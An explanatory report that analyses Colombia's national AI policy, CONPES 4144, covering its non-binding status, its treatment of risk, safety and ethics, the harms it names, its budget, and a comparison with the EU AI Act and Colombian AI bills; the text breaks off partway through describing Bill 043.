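# How Colombia's AI policy, CONPES 4144, treats AI risks, ethics and safety

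## What CONPES 4144 is and how it defines risk and ethics

CONPES 4144 is Colombia's national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES, by its Spanish acronym) approved it on 14 February 2025. The *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) has one general aim, which is to build the country's capacity to research, develop, adopt and use AI ethically and sustainably, and so to drive social and economic change by 2030. It assigns 106 actions to ministries and agencies, at an estimated cost of about 479 billion pesos. A fair part of the text covers risk and ethics, but the policy is mainly a plan to increase the use of AI in Colombia, which is low by the policy's own figures.

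### Whom the policy binds

Under the Gobierno de Colombia's *Decreto 1869 de 2017* (2017), CONPES is a collegiate body without legal personality that advises the national government. It is neither a legislature nor a regulator. Its members are the president, the vice-president, the ministers and the director of the National Planning Department (DNP). The DNP drafts its papers and tracks their execution. A CONPES document is therefore something like a written cabinet decision, in which the government agrees on a diagnosis, divides the work among its own bodies and sets dates.

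The last chapter of CONPES 4144 makes the addressees plain. It consists of requests (the Spanish verb is *solicitar*) to six public bodies: the DNP, the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC), the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias), the education and labour ministries, and the Administrative Department of the Presidency (Dapre). A general request asks every public body involved to find the money within its own sector's medium-term spending limits. All of them report progress every six months. (The drafters count eight such reports in total, though their own timetable lists twelve.)

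No company is on that list, and CONPES 4144 imposes no duties, permit requirements or fines on companies. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model nobody can explain breaks no law by ignoring the policy, but it may well break Law 1581 of 2012, which protects personal data whether or not AI is involved. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), the data protection authority, can punish violations of that law. Its duties come from Congress and would exist without CONPES 4144.

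It is less clear how far a CONPES document binds the public bodies themselves. Herrera-Kit and Centeno (2025) analysed 20 of these documents and found them understood in two ways, as a format for presenting a government policy and as a policy that combines other instruments. They conclude that legal norms play a considerable part in Colombian planning, but leave open how this affects whether the policies are binding. In practice, the pressure is political, because the ministers who must carry out the work belong to the council that approved it. ESAP (2026), the state's school of public administration, described the policy as "guidelines" when introducing it in a leaflet of 4 March 2026.

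### From the 2019 policy to the 2025 one

Colombia had an earlier AI policy, CONPES 3975, the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019). It was the country's first policy to recognise that AI speeds up digital transformation, and one of its strands contained 21 actions to prepare for AI and related technologies. The policy ended in 2022 without addressing who should govern AI, or how.

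The government addressed ethics separately. In March 2021 it published an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence, with advice for the public sector and suggestions for putting principles into practice, some of which Decree 1263 of 2022 repeated. CONPES 4144 acknowledges two weaknesses in the framework: it predates the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), and it included no way to check whether anyone followed it. In February 2024 MinCiencias launched an AI roadmap that called for effective governance structures, new ethical standards and ethics audits. The action plan that the council approved a year later does not include the audits.

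The second draft of the policy, the DNP's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), is dated 6 August 2024 and warns in a footnote that its content was not final until the council approved it. The public had until 15 August to comment, and nine days is short for a policy that runs to 2030. A group of civil society organisations wrote to the DNP and two other government bodies to ask for an extension to 28 August, citing the state's own policy on citizen participation. The draft describes more than 15 technical roundtables, in which 150 representatives of different sectors produced over 200 proposals. But it also reports that the 2023 Latin American AI Index gave Colombia close to zero out of 100 for involving society in its AI strategy, while Chile scored 100.

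More government bodies became involved between the draft and the approved policy. The draft's title page names the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and "other entities", and the approved version adds Dapre and the ministries of defence, labour, commerce and education.

### Six axes

CONPES divides the policy into six strands of work, or axes:

1. Ethics and governance
2. Data and infrastructure
3. Research, development and innovation
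4. Skills and digital talent
5. Risk mitigation
6. Use and adoption of AI in public bodies, companies and regions

The first four axes are "enablers", a term taken from the European Commission's AI Watch for the components and conditions that make it easier to develop and adopt AI. They are meant to support both remaining axes. Better data infrastructure, for example, should help a ministry adopt AI and also make the result less biased.

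CONPES 4144 groups ethics with bandwidth and computing power as things a country needs in order to have AI, and puts the harms in a separate axis. This is defensible, because people adopt what they trust, and CONPES 4144 argues that governments must be able to assess and reduce risks if trust is to grow. But the grouping treats ethics as a means to adoption and leaves unclear what should happen when the two conflict.

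### Risk: a formula without a calculation

The conceptual chapter begins with a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies that includes Colombia. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the information it receives, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. CONPES 4144 then explains that machine-learning algorithms find patterns in large amounts of data, and that people often cannot follow how those patterns lead to a particular result. Someone who cannot follow a decision cannot verify or redirect it, so people become less involved in decisions about others. If the training data are also too few or too uniform, the system may discriminate against whole groups.

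All such unwanted effects count as risks. To say how large a risk is, the drafters borrow from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body that published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Risk is a function of two quantities,

$$R = f(m, p),$$

where $m$ is the magnitude of the harm if an event occurs and $p$ is the probability that it does occur. The harm may fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment or the planet.

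CONPES 4144 does not specify $f$. The simplest choice is the product $m \times p$, the expected harm, which gives a harm of size 10 with one chance in ten the same weight as a harm of size 1,000 with one chance in a thousand. Giving catastrophes extra weight would require a different $f$. The policy can leave $f$ open because its body does not estimate $m$ or $p$ for any use of AI, score any use, or rank uses.

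CONPES 4144 borrows a set of risk labels from the consultancy McKinsey (long-term or medium-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or localised, high-impact or low-impact), but does not use them to sort AI uses. It calls the perceived risk of job losses "medium", based on an opinion poll in which 69% of Colombian respondents expected AI to cause job losses. The poll measures worry rather than either of the two quantities in the formula. The only ranking of risks comes from the World Economic Forum's 2024 report on global risks, which placed misinformation fifth and the adverse outcomes of AI sixth out of 34 over a ten-year horizon. That ranking compares AI with other global risks, not one use of AI with another. Annex A, the action plan, records an order of importance for the government's tasks, not for risks.

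The definition is reasonable, but it does not help officials set priorities. An official with a small budget could not tell from it whether to look first at a chatbot on a ministry's website, a hiring tool or an algorithm that helps decide who receives a subsidy.

### Operational safety

Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, and most of what the policy says about *seguridad* concerns security problems such as intrusions, identity theft and lost data. The conceptual chapter separately defines *seguridad operacional*, or operational safety, which concerns the damage an AI system may do when it fails in use. Under this definition, also taken from NIST, an AI system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a situation that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

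CONPES 4144 gives two examples: a self-driving car should not injure a pedestrian or damage other vehicles, and a medical system should not give a wrong diagnosis that puts a patient's life at risk. The examples are better than the sentence that introduces them, which mentions only harm to users, because they also cover people who are not using the system, such as pedestrians. In both examples the system fails at a known task, so it is at least possible to describe the failure in advance.

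CONPES 4144 lists four ways to make systems safer in this sense: developers should follow responsible practices in design, development and deployment; deployers should receive clear information on responsible use; deployers and end users should make responsible decisions; and someone should explain and document the risks based on empirical evidence. Each of these needs an actor with a reason to do it, and the plan of action does little to provide one. It never uses the term "operational safety" and assigns no body to test a car or a diagnostic system before people rely on it.

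### Ethics: a definition and two sets of principles

CONPES 4144 bases its definition of ethics on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Colombia endorsed the Recommendation in November 2021 according to one chapter of the policy and in 2022 according to another. Ethics in this sense is a systematic reflection on norms, based on an evolving and multicultural framework of values, principles and actions. It can guide societies in dealing responsibly with the known and unknown effects of AI on people, societies, the environment and ecosystems. Its points of reference are human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm.

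The strongest part of the definition is that ethics gives societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies. However, the plan of action does not identify any use of AI that Colombia would refuse, or include a procedure for a public body to decide to refuse one.

The other source is the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which Colombia adopted on 22 May 2019. The policy lists five principles:

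- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

In the Spanish text, the fifth entry continues into "national policies and international cooperation". This belongs to a separate part of the OECD document, which advises governments on matters such as research funding and skills.

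The UNESCO and OECD principles overlap considerably, but UNESCO puts more weight on the common good and fair access to AI's benefits, while the OECD's list reads more like a description of a trustworthy product. Neither set is enforceable. A principle such as "transparency and explainability" becomes a rule only when someone decides who must explain what, to whom, and what happens if they do not.

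### The gap in verification

CONPES 4144 acknowledges that Colombia's means of verifying compliance with the ethical principles are insufficient. The frameworks Colombia adopted did not provide for the institutions or technical skills needed to verify, measure or follow up on compliance.

In the international rankings that CONPES 4144 cites, Colombia scores well where an index counts frameworks. It received 74.98 out of 100 for governance in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, a score the policy attributes mainly to existing rules on data protection, cybersecurity and regulatory experiments. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers human rights and ethical principles across an AI system's life cycle, ranks Colombia 48th of 138 countries and gives it 18.66 points out of 100 for the capacities that responsible AI requires.

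The state knows little about its own use of AI. Its only formal source is a management questionnaire that public bodies fill in about themselves. In 2022, only three of the questionnaire's 436 fields concerned AI, and some bodies answered those three by naming other digital technologies. Without a reliable list of its algorithms, the government cannot check them against the five principles. In the private sector, a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey found that 29% of the Colombian companies it asked analyse how their algorithms make decisions.

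Colombia also has no body clearly in charge of AI policy. An interagency AI roundtable has existed since 2023, but no legal instrument defines its scope or rank. A decree that same year restructured the committee that used to coordinate digital policy. Members of Congress filed at least seven AI bills in the 2023–2024 session. Some were based on risk, some on self-regulation, and some on particular technologies. CONPES 4144 interprets this variety as a lack of agreement on what the country wants.

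Against all this CONPES plans four main instruments, each due in 2025:

| Instrument | Lead body | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Governance model | Dapre | Roles, participation and evaluation of the policy, with a legal instrument to follow |
| National advisory council of AI experts | MinCiencias | Advice to the government on research, guidelines, policies and projects |
| Rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice | Dapre | For national public bodies that develop or use AI |
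| Recommendations | MinCiencias | For companies, universities and private research organisations |

The DNP is also to build the state's capacity for foresight during 2025, so that policy can keep pace with the technology. Between 2028 and 2030 it is to involve local authorities in evaluating the policy and help them include the ethical guidelines in their development plans. Until then, the guidelines for public bodies apply only at the national level, although CONPES 4144 describes local governments as the weaker part of the state in handling data.

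The governance model is the most ambitious of the four. Dapre must design it with companies, universities, civil society, local authorities and other branches of the state, and it must include ways to monitor ethical impact and effects on fundamental rights. But this monitoring applies to the national policy, so it might show that the 106 actions are going well without detecting that a hospital's diagnostic software works poorly for patients from one region.

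The last two instruments in the table belong to a line of action whose title refers to mechanisms for verifying and evaluating ethical principles in the public and private sectors. The line itself provides guidance, with no inspector, test or duty to report, and it gives companies only recommendations. Dapre may choose binding rules for public bodies, since the wording allows "regulations" as well as codes of practice. This is the only place in the ethics axis where a principle could become an obligation. The specific requests in the policy's last chapter include the governance model and the expert council but neither of these two instruments, which rest on CONPES's approval of the plan as a whole.

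## The harms the policy names and what it proposes against each

Before 2025, Colombia had no public policy specifically on the risks of AI, though officials dealt with some of them through policies on digital security, intellectual property and gender equality. In the fifth axis of CONPES 4144, the DNP sorts the harms into six groups and sets 21 actions against them. The evidence comes mostly from international rankings, opinion surveys and companies with a commercial interest, and little of it measures AI's effects on people in Colombia.

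### Security

The policy's diagnosis of security problems covers computer security in general. The DNP cites two indexes from 2020: an exposure index from the website PasswordManagers.co, which ranked Colombia 54th of 108 countries, and the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, which ranked it 81st of 182. In a 2022 survey by DANE, the national statistics office, 59% of industrial and commercial firms used security protocols or procedures, compared with 74% of firms in other sectors. The World Bank's 2023 review of Colombia's digital economy added that the state cannot adequately supervise data protection in public bodies, and that local governments are not fully included in national cybersecurity plans.

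None of these figures separates attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI from other attacks, and both rankings predate public chatbots. A newer count by CCIT, a Colombian industry chamber for computing and telecommunications, found 77,866 complaints of computer crime in 2024, 23% more than in 2023, but it doesn't separate out AI either.

MinTIC is responsible for most of the work. In 2025 it is to update the state's information security and privacy model and write a technical model of minimum security capabilities. By 2026 it is to update the national digital security model with recommendations for the private sector. These three actions could easily result in a single document, since their descriptions overlap heavily and two of them share most of a paragraph. In 2026 MinTIC is also to publish a catalogue of official guidance on using AI safely.

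Colombia Compra Eficiente, the procurement agency, is to set up a mechanism by 2026 through which public bodies can buy security products and services. This is the most concrete of the security measures because it could give a ministry protection it did not have before. Dapre's guidelines on safe use in public bodies, with training for managers and security staff, run only from 2027 to 2030. MinTIC's *Uso responsable de la IA*, a guide for national public bodies, already covers some of the same topics and ties the use of AI to the security and privacy model. CCIT considers a national digital security agency crucial, but the risk-mitigation axis does not create one.

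### Misinformation and deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI, often of a real person. The DNP discusses deepfakes and misinformation under privacy, partly because a deepfake can misuse somebody's personal data. It cites an OECD survey in which about 58% of Colombians could tell real information from mistaken information, and about 46% could tell it from false information. Trust in the news fell from 40% to 35% between 2021 and 2023, which the DNP attributes to both political polarisation and misinformation. These figures suggest that the public is fairly easy to mislead, with or without AI.

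The policy's only figure on AI-made fakes in Colombia is a 433% rise in deepfake fraud in the first quarter of 2024. The DNP took it from a report on Latin America by Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the threat. In a press release on worldwide data for the same quarter, Sumsub (2024) said it had analysed millions of checks on its own platform and detected thousands of deepfakes. It published growth rates by country but no case counts by country.

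Without the case counts, the percentage increases mean little. A 433% rise could be from 3 cases to 16, or from 300 to 1,600. Sumsub reported increases of 3,000% in Bulgaria, 900% in Moldova and 500% in both Mexico and South Africa, and such round figures are what very small starting counts would produce. The count can also rise because Sumsub gains customers or improves its detector. Its checks catch people impersonating someone else to a business, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, so they are poor evidence about fake videos of politicians, although Sumsub's co-founder argues that the trend reflects the wider digital world.

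The DNP makes a better case on sexual deepfakes, citing Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, for the estimate that about 95% of deepfakes on the internet are sexual content made without consent. Between 2025 and 2027, the Communications Regulation Commission is to run an information and prevention strategy on gender-based violence committed with AI tools, aimed at civil society and the authorities that protect citizens' rights. The action does not mention a procedure for taking images down or help for the people shown in them.

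Dapre is to run an awareness campaign on false information in general from 2028 to 2030, teaching people to judge how reliable their sources are. The DNP justifies early action on AI risks with the World Economic Forum's 2024 report, which placed misinformation among the top global risks for the next two years, a period that will have ended before the campaign begins. The DNP gives no reason for the wait, and the policy's last chapter repeats the request to Dapre without a date. The only earlier measure is a 2026 MinTIC strategy to help public bodies identify verifiable information that comes from AI systems.

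### Jobs

According to the DNP, between 26% and 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean could be exposed to replacement as a result of generative AI. It cites the International Labour Organization (ILO). The range appears in a working paper of the ILO and the World Bank, but Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, used it for every job that generative AI might affect in any way. They divided those jobs into three groups:

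- 2% to 5% of all employment could face full automation.
- 8% to 14% could gain from augmentation, in which AI takes over some tasks and a person remains essential for most of the others.
- 14% to 21% belong to a "big unknown" that could go either way.

The groups rest on scores from an earlier study, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, rated 3,123 typical tasks from 436 occupational groups. A score near 0 meant that such a model could not do the task, and 1 meant that it could do it without a human. For each occupation, the researchers took the mean score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the scores differ from task to task. An occupation has high automation potential if

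$$\mu > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu - \sigma > 0.5,$$

so that nearly all of its tasks score high. It has augmentation potential if

$$\mu < 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + \sigma > 0.6,$$

so that most tasks score low but a few score high. An occupation with a mean of 0.7 and a deviation of 0.1 falls into the automation group, while one with a mean of 0.35 and a deviation of 0.3 falls into the augmentation group. The "big unknown" lies between them.

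Gmyrek and colleagues warn against reading the total as the share of jobs exposed to automation, which is more or less how the DNP read it. Even if every job in the unknown group turned out to be automatable, the share would be at most 26%, the bottom of the DNP's range. The range runs from the least exposed countries, such as Ecuador and Bolivia, to the most exposed, Uruguay and Costa Rica, so it does not express uncertainty about Colombia. The DNP does not give a figure for Colombia, although the study covers the country.

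The risk is still not small after this correction. The scores assume a model about as capable as GPT-4, and the researchers expected that agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) could move jobs out of the unknown group. Agents are now ordinary commercial products, so 2% to 5% probably underestimates what AI could technically automate. How many people lose their jobs also depends on prices, demand and how quickly employers adopt the technology.

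The study would have helped the government decide whom to protect. On average, the share of women's jobs exposed to automation is twice the share of men's. The most exposed workers tend to be young, urban and fairly well educated, with formal jobs in finance or public administration. According to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a summary of the study, Colombia's slow adoption of digital tools will not shield them, because most already use digital technology at work. Poor digital access mainly hurts the workers who could benefit from AI. It holds back up to half of the jobs in the region that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million jobs.

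The Ministry of Labour leads both actions on jobs. By 2026 it is to study how digital transformation changes supply and demand across occupations. From 2025 to 2030 it is to run a strategy with the national training service and the public employment service to protect workers from automation. The strategy includes retraining and information on labour rights, and it is one of the few measures in the axis that could directly help an individual. Neither action mentions women, office staff or software that schedules and supervises workers, although the DNP lists such software among the uses of AI that affect job quality.

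### Privacy and Law 1581

Law 1581 of 2012 gives people the right to know, update, correct and delete the data that others hold about them, and to withdraw their consent. A 2013 decree regulates part of the law. The DNP considers the law robust for its time, but Congress passed it before the boom in large-scale data analysis. The law also assumes that people actively manage their data, but they often have little information about it or control over it.

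Language models can leak personal data from their training text. A model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, when it predicts badly. If the training text includes a person's name followed by a phone number, the model may memorise the number, and somebody who types the name may then get the number back. The DNP quotes a 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, on this kind of leak.

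To use her rights under Law 1581, the owner of that phone number would first have to find out that it was in the training data and that the model can reproduce it. Deletion would still be difficult because the model's weights contain no separate entry for her number. The company would have to retrain the model, alter it or filter its answers. The DNP also worries about systems that process data without human intervention, because it may be unclear who gave permission and who is liable.

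The heading of this part of the diagnosis refers to a high level of privacy violations, but the evidence for that is thin. The DNP counts at least 13 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from around the world. One is a research study, and the DNP does not identify any as Colombian. The policy's bibliography lists better local evidence, which the privacy diagnosis does not use. It is a SIC notice from January 2024 that reports more than 2,300 data protection complaints a month, not limited to AI.

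The SIC leads both measures. In 2025 it is to compare data protection rules and good practice and recommend how to keep Colombian law up to date. From 2026 to 2030 it is to publish an annual report on AI's possible harms to privacy, using the security incidents in its national register of databases. That source is too narrow, because the register may never include cases where a model outputs someone's phone number or infers their political views.

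The DNP also writes that the results of AI data processing must follow rules, be transparent, have human supervision and be known to the person concerned. This is close to a legal standard, but no action in the axis makes it one. The axis also does not revive the SIC's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial space that opened in 2021 and closed in 2022. In the sandbox, the SIC helped companies build privacy into AI projects from the start, which a yearly report cannot do.

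### Bias and exclusion

Under this heading the DNP combines two problems: people who cannot use AI and people whom AI treats unfairly. It provides ample Colombian evidence on access. Only 36.5% of households with indigenous members have internet access. In 2021, 56% of people with disabilities did not use the internet, up from 54% a year earlier, and only 40.8% of people over 65 used it. The DNP also recognises that a person may belong to several of these groups and fall further behind as a result.

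The DNP reports that 6.21% of women and 8.35% of men can use a programming language, but it compares the women's figure with a national average of 9.3%. An average of the two groups cannot be higher than both, so either the figures describe different populations or one of them is wrong.

The policy's evidence of unfair treatment comes almost entirely from abroad. The DNP mentions search engines that associate "emotional" with women and "intelligent" with men, a company's hiring tool that favoured white men, and voice recognition that rejects transgender people. It cites UNESCO tests in which 70% of Llama 2's outputs about LGBTIQ+ people and 60% of GPT-2's were negative. Those models date from 2023 and 2019, so the rates may not hold for current ones. As evidence that Colombians know too little about bias, the DNP cites the finding that only 3.8% of social media messages dealt with AI and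 social bias, but this is a very indirect measure of knowledge.

Elsewhere in the policy, the DNP cites research by Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena that identified 113 uses of automated decision systems, some of them AI, in Colombia's public sector. These systems would have been an obvious place to look for bias, but the DNP does not examine any of them in the diagnosis, and the axis includes no plan to do so.

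The Ministry of the Interior is to carry out activities between 2025 and 2027 to prevent and reduce AI risks to the rights of ethnic groups, LGBTIQ+ people and historically excluded groups. The policy's description of this action does not specify the activities.

### Intellectual property, the environment, and physical and mental harm

On the remaining harms, the DNP acknowledges that it has no studies of AI's effect on intellectual property in Colombia and no data on the natural resources AI uses there. Intellectual property still gets four actions between 2025 and 2030, twice as many as jobs or privacy. The DNP is to carry out a study and regular monitoring, the trade ministry and related agencies are to strengthen protection, and the culture ministry is to develop a strategy for the audiovisual and media industries. The environment ministry is to write technical guidelines on energy use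 by 2026, but these don't cover the water used to cool data centres, which the diagnosis mentions.

For physical and mental harm, the DNP relies on two international collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 700 risks that researchers extracted from existing documents, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. The AI Incident Database records actual events, such as a chess robot breaking a seven-year-old boy's finger, but its reports can't be used to calculate a rate of injury. The DNP describes the effects so far as minimal. That seems fair for physical injuries, but the DNP also notes that Colombia has no statistics on mental harm from digital technology. MinTIC is to update the standards for reporting AI-related digital security incidents between 2025 and 2028, and the health ministry is to review research on AI and mental health by 2027. A wrong diagnosis by a medical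 system may not count as a security incident, although the policy gives it as an example of an operational safety failure.

### Twenty-one actions and 1.6% of the budget

The table sorts the 21 actions by what each would produce. A few could go in another row, because the DNP uses "strategy" for many things.

| Kind | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and models | 6 | Three security models; safe use in public bodies; verifiable information in public bodies; energy use |
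| Campaigns and awareness | 5 | Catalogue of guidance; false information; gender-based violence; excluded groups; audiovisual and media industries |
| Studies | 4 | Labour market; data protection law; intellectual property; mental health |
| Monitoring | 3 | Privacy; intellectual property; security incidents |
| Services and capacity | 3 | Buying security products; protecting and retraining workers; strengthening intellectual property bodies |

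Fifteen of the 21 actions produce documents or raise awareness, and none compensates people harmed by an AI system. The action on security incidents comes closest to imposing a duty, because it is meant to make each public body responsible for monitoring its own incidents. Studies are a sensible start where the state knows little, as with intellectual property and energy, but they are harder to defend as the main response to problems the DNP has already described in detail, such as the gaps in Law 1581.

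The DNP's cost estimates look lopsided:

| Axis | Millions of pesos | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ethics and governance | 634 | 0.13% |
| Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.3% |
| Research, development and innovation | 11,160 | 2.3% |
| Skills and digital talent | 18,522 | 3.9% |
| Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.6% |
| Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.8% |
| **Total** | **479,273** | **100%** |

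The 37-fold difference between funding for data and infrastructure and funding for risk does not measure how much the government cares about each. A data centre needs buildings, machines and electricity, while a few officials can write a guideline in months. A good rule on automated decisions might cost almost nothing to draft and protect millions of people. The SIC's ordinary budget for enforcing Law 1581 is also separate from these figures.

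The figures are more useful as a guide to the kind of protection the government has planned. The risk mitigation axis averages about 370 million pesos per action, in several cases spread over four to six years. It is cheap largely because it includes no inspectors, testing laboratories or support for victims, which would need salaries and equipment every year. Even the money in the table is not secure, because each body estimated the cost of its own actions and must find the funds itself. A ministry that runs short can postpone an awareness campaign more easily than a data centre it has already begun to build.

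## Voluntary measures or binding rules: the policy beside the EU AI Act

CONPES 4144 assigns its actions to public bodies, while the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on the companies that make and use AI. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It treats AI much as EU law already treats lifts or toys, where a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, notes that the Act covers firms anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A company in Medellín that sells AI software to a customer in Madrid therefore has to comply.

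The policy's bibliography does not list the EU AI Act, and its diagnosis does not discuss it. This is odd, because the DNP recommends comparison with other countries as a core method for designing AI policy and warns that initiatives launched in reaction to AI may lack such comparison.

### How the EU AI Act works

The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some practices outright (originally eight), including manipulating people in ways they cannot notice, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The DNP shares this last concern and cites a study by Mental Health Europe on employers who try to read workers' feelings from their outward appearance, but none of the 21 risk-mitigation actions limits the practice.

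High-risk systems are legal under the EU AI Act but come with many duties. They are either AI built into products that EU safety law already covers or AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing, where a bad decision can seriously harm someone's rights.

Transparency duties apply to a few kinds of system whatever their risk level. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Makers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The act places no new duties on most other AI, such as spam filters and film recommendations.

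A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into their own products. Their developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their failures or misuse could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations per second, would reach that level in

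$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 29 days. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The highest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For most other violations, including those of the high-risk duties, the maximum for a large company with turnover $T$ is

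$$\max(€15\text{ million},\ 0.03\,T),$$

and a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the two amounts instead. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could thus pay up to €60 million, and a small vendor with €20 million up to €600,000. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most of the rest.

### What the digital omnibus changed

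The EU's first substantive amendment to the Act, known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures, and that the EU wanted companies to have them before the duties applied.

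The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. CONPES 4144 responds to the first problem with an information and prevention strategy.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
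| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Commission's power to fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026; for marking the output of generative systems already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| Two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

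The high-risk rules, which would matter most to a job applicant or someone claiming a subsidy, have therefore not protected anyone yet. Until they apply, Europeans depend on data protection and equality law, as Colombians do, but European data protection law is stronger on this point because it restricts important decisions made entirely by machine.

### One hiring algorithm under both systems

The DNP describes an online retailer that discovered in 2018 that its software for screening CVs favoured white men and automatically excluded applications with terms associated with women. The company was Amazon. Reuters, which broke the story that October, gave a somewhat different account, in which the experimental tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and Amazon had already abandoned the project.

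The engineers had trained the tool on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The tool learned from those CVs to favour the kind of applicant who had dominated in the past. Deleting the word "women's" would not have solved the problem, because a college, a sport or a gap in employment can also indicate an applicant's sex.

Suppose that a vendor puts a similar tool on the EU market after 2 December 2027. Because the tool evaluates individual people, the vendor cannot use the Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. Before selling it, the vendor must:

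1. identify the risks to applicants' rights and reduce them
2. examine the training data for gaps and for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination
3. write technical documentation, and instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limits
4. design the tool to keep logs and to let a person understand and overrule its scores
5. assess whether the tool complies, sign a declaration and register it in an EU database

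If the vendor's tests show the tool shortlisting 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 120 of 1,000 equally qualified women (12%), a woman's chance is 0.6 times a man's. The vendor has to look for such a gap and act on it, but the Act sets no acceptable ratio. The omnibus makes some of these tests easier because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This helps most with characteristics such as ethnicity and disability, which EU law treats as especially sensitive.

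The employer must also follow the instructions, put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities, and if the decision seriously affects her, she can ask the employer to explain what part the AI played in it.

These protections have gaps. The vendor assesses its own hiring software, without an outside inspector. Tools sold before the deadline are exempt from most of the rules unless their design changes significantly. The Act also gives the applicant no right to compensation, so she would have to sue for it under other laws.

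In Colombia, CONPES 4144 would not require the vendor or the employer to do anything. MinCiencias was to write recommendations for companies, but both could ignore them.

Existing Colombian law requires more. Under Law 1581, the employer generally needs the applicant's consent and must tell her why it is collecting her data. The SIC can fine a company up to 2,000 times the monthly minimum wage for violations. In August 2024, the SIC also instructed organisations to carry out a privacy impact study before developing AI likely to pose a high risk to people. The constitution prohibits sex discrimination, and the DNP lists two laws on women's equality, Law 823 of 2003 and Law 2117 of 2021. In some cases, the applicant could also use the *tutela*, a fast court procedure for protecting constitutional rights.

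She would struggle mainly to prove discrimination, because she knows only that nobody called her for an interview. No AI-specific rule in Colombia requires the employer to tell her that software ranked her CV, or the vendor to keep the logs that would show how. Law 1581 lets her see her data but does not expressly entitle her to the reasons for her score. Discrimination is illegal in both Colombia and the EU, but the EU's rules would give her a better chance of discovering it.

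### Colombia's AI bills

The government that wrote CONPES 4144 also wanted a binding law. On 7 May 2025, less than three months after the policy's approval, the science minister, Yesenia Olaya, and the ICT minister, Julián Molina, filed an AI bill. Their announcement, Gobierno de Colombia's *Para regular y desarrollar la tecnología en el país* (2025), argued that AI needs limits that protect human dignity. MinCiencias followed that bill with Bill 043 of 2025, which merged more than thirteen initiatives. MinCiencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025) presented the new bill as adaptive, favourable to innovation and centred on managing risk.

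Bill 043 borrowed heavily from the EU. The journalist Juan Sebastián Lozano compares its risk levels to a traffic light in Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*:

- Red covered hidden manipulation, social scoring and live facial recognition in public places, which only a judge could authorise in urgent cases such as a search for a missing person.
- Yellow covered uses such as hiring, state subsidies, predictions of reoffending, and investigations by police and prosecutors. These would be legal under strict supervision.
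- Green covered everything else, with light rules that mainly required people to be told about the use of AI.

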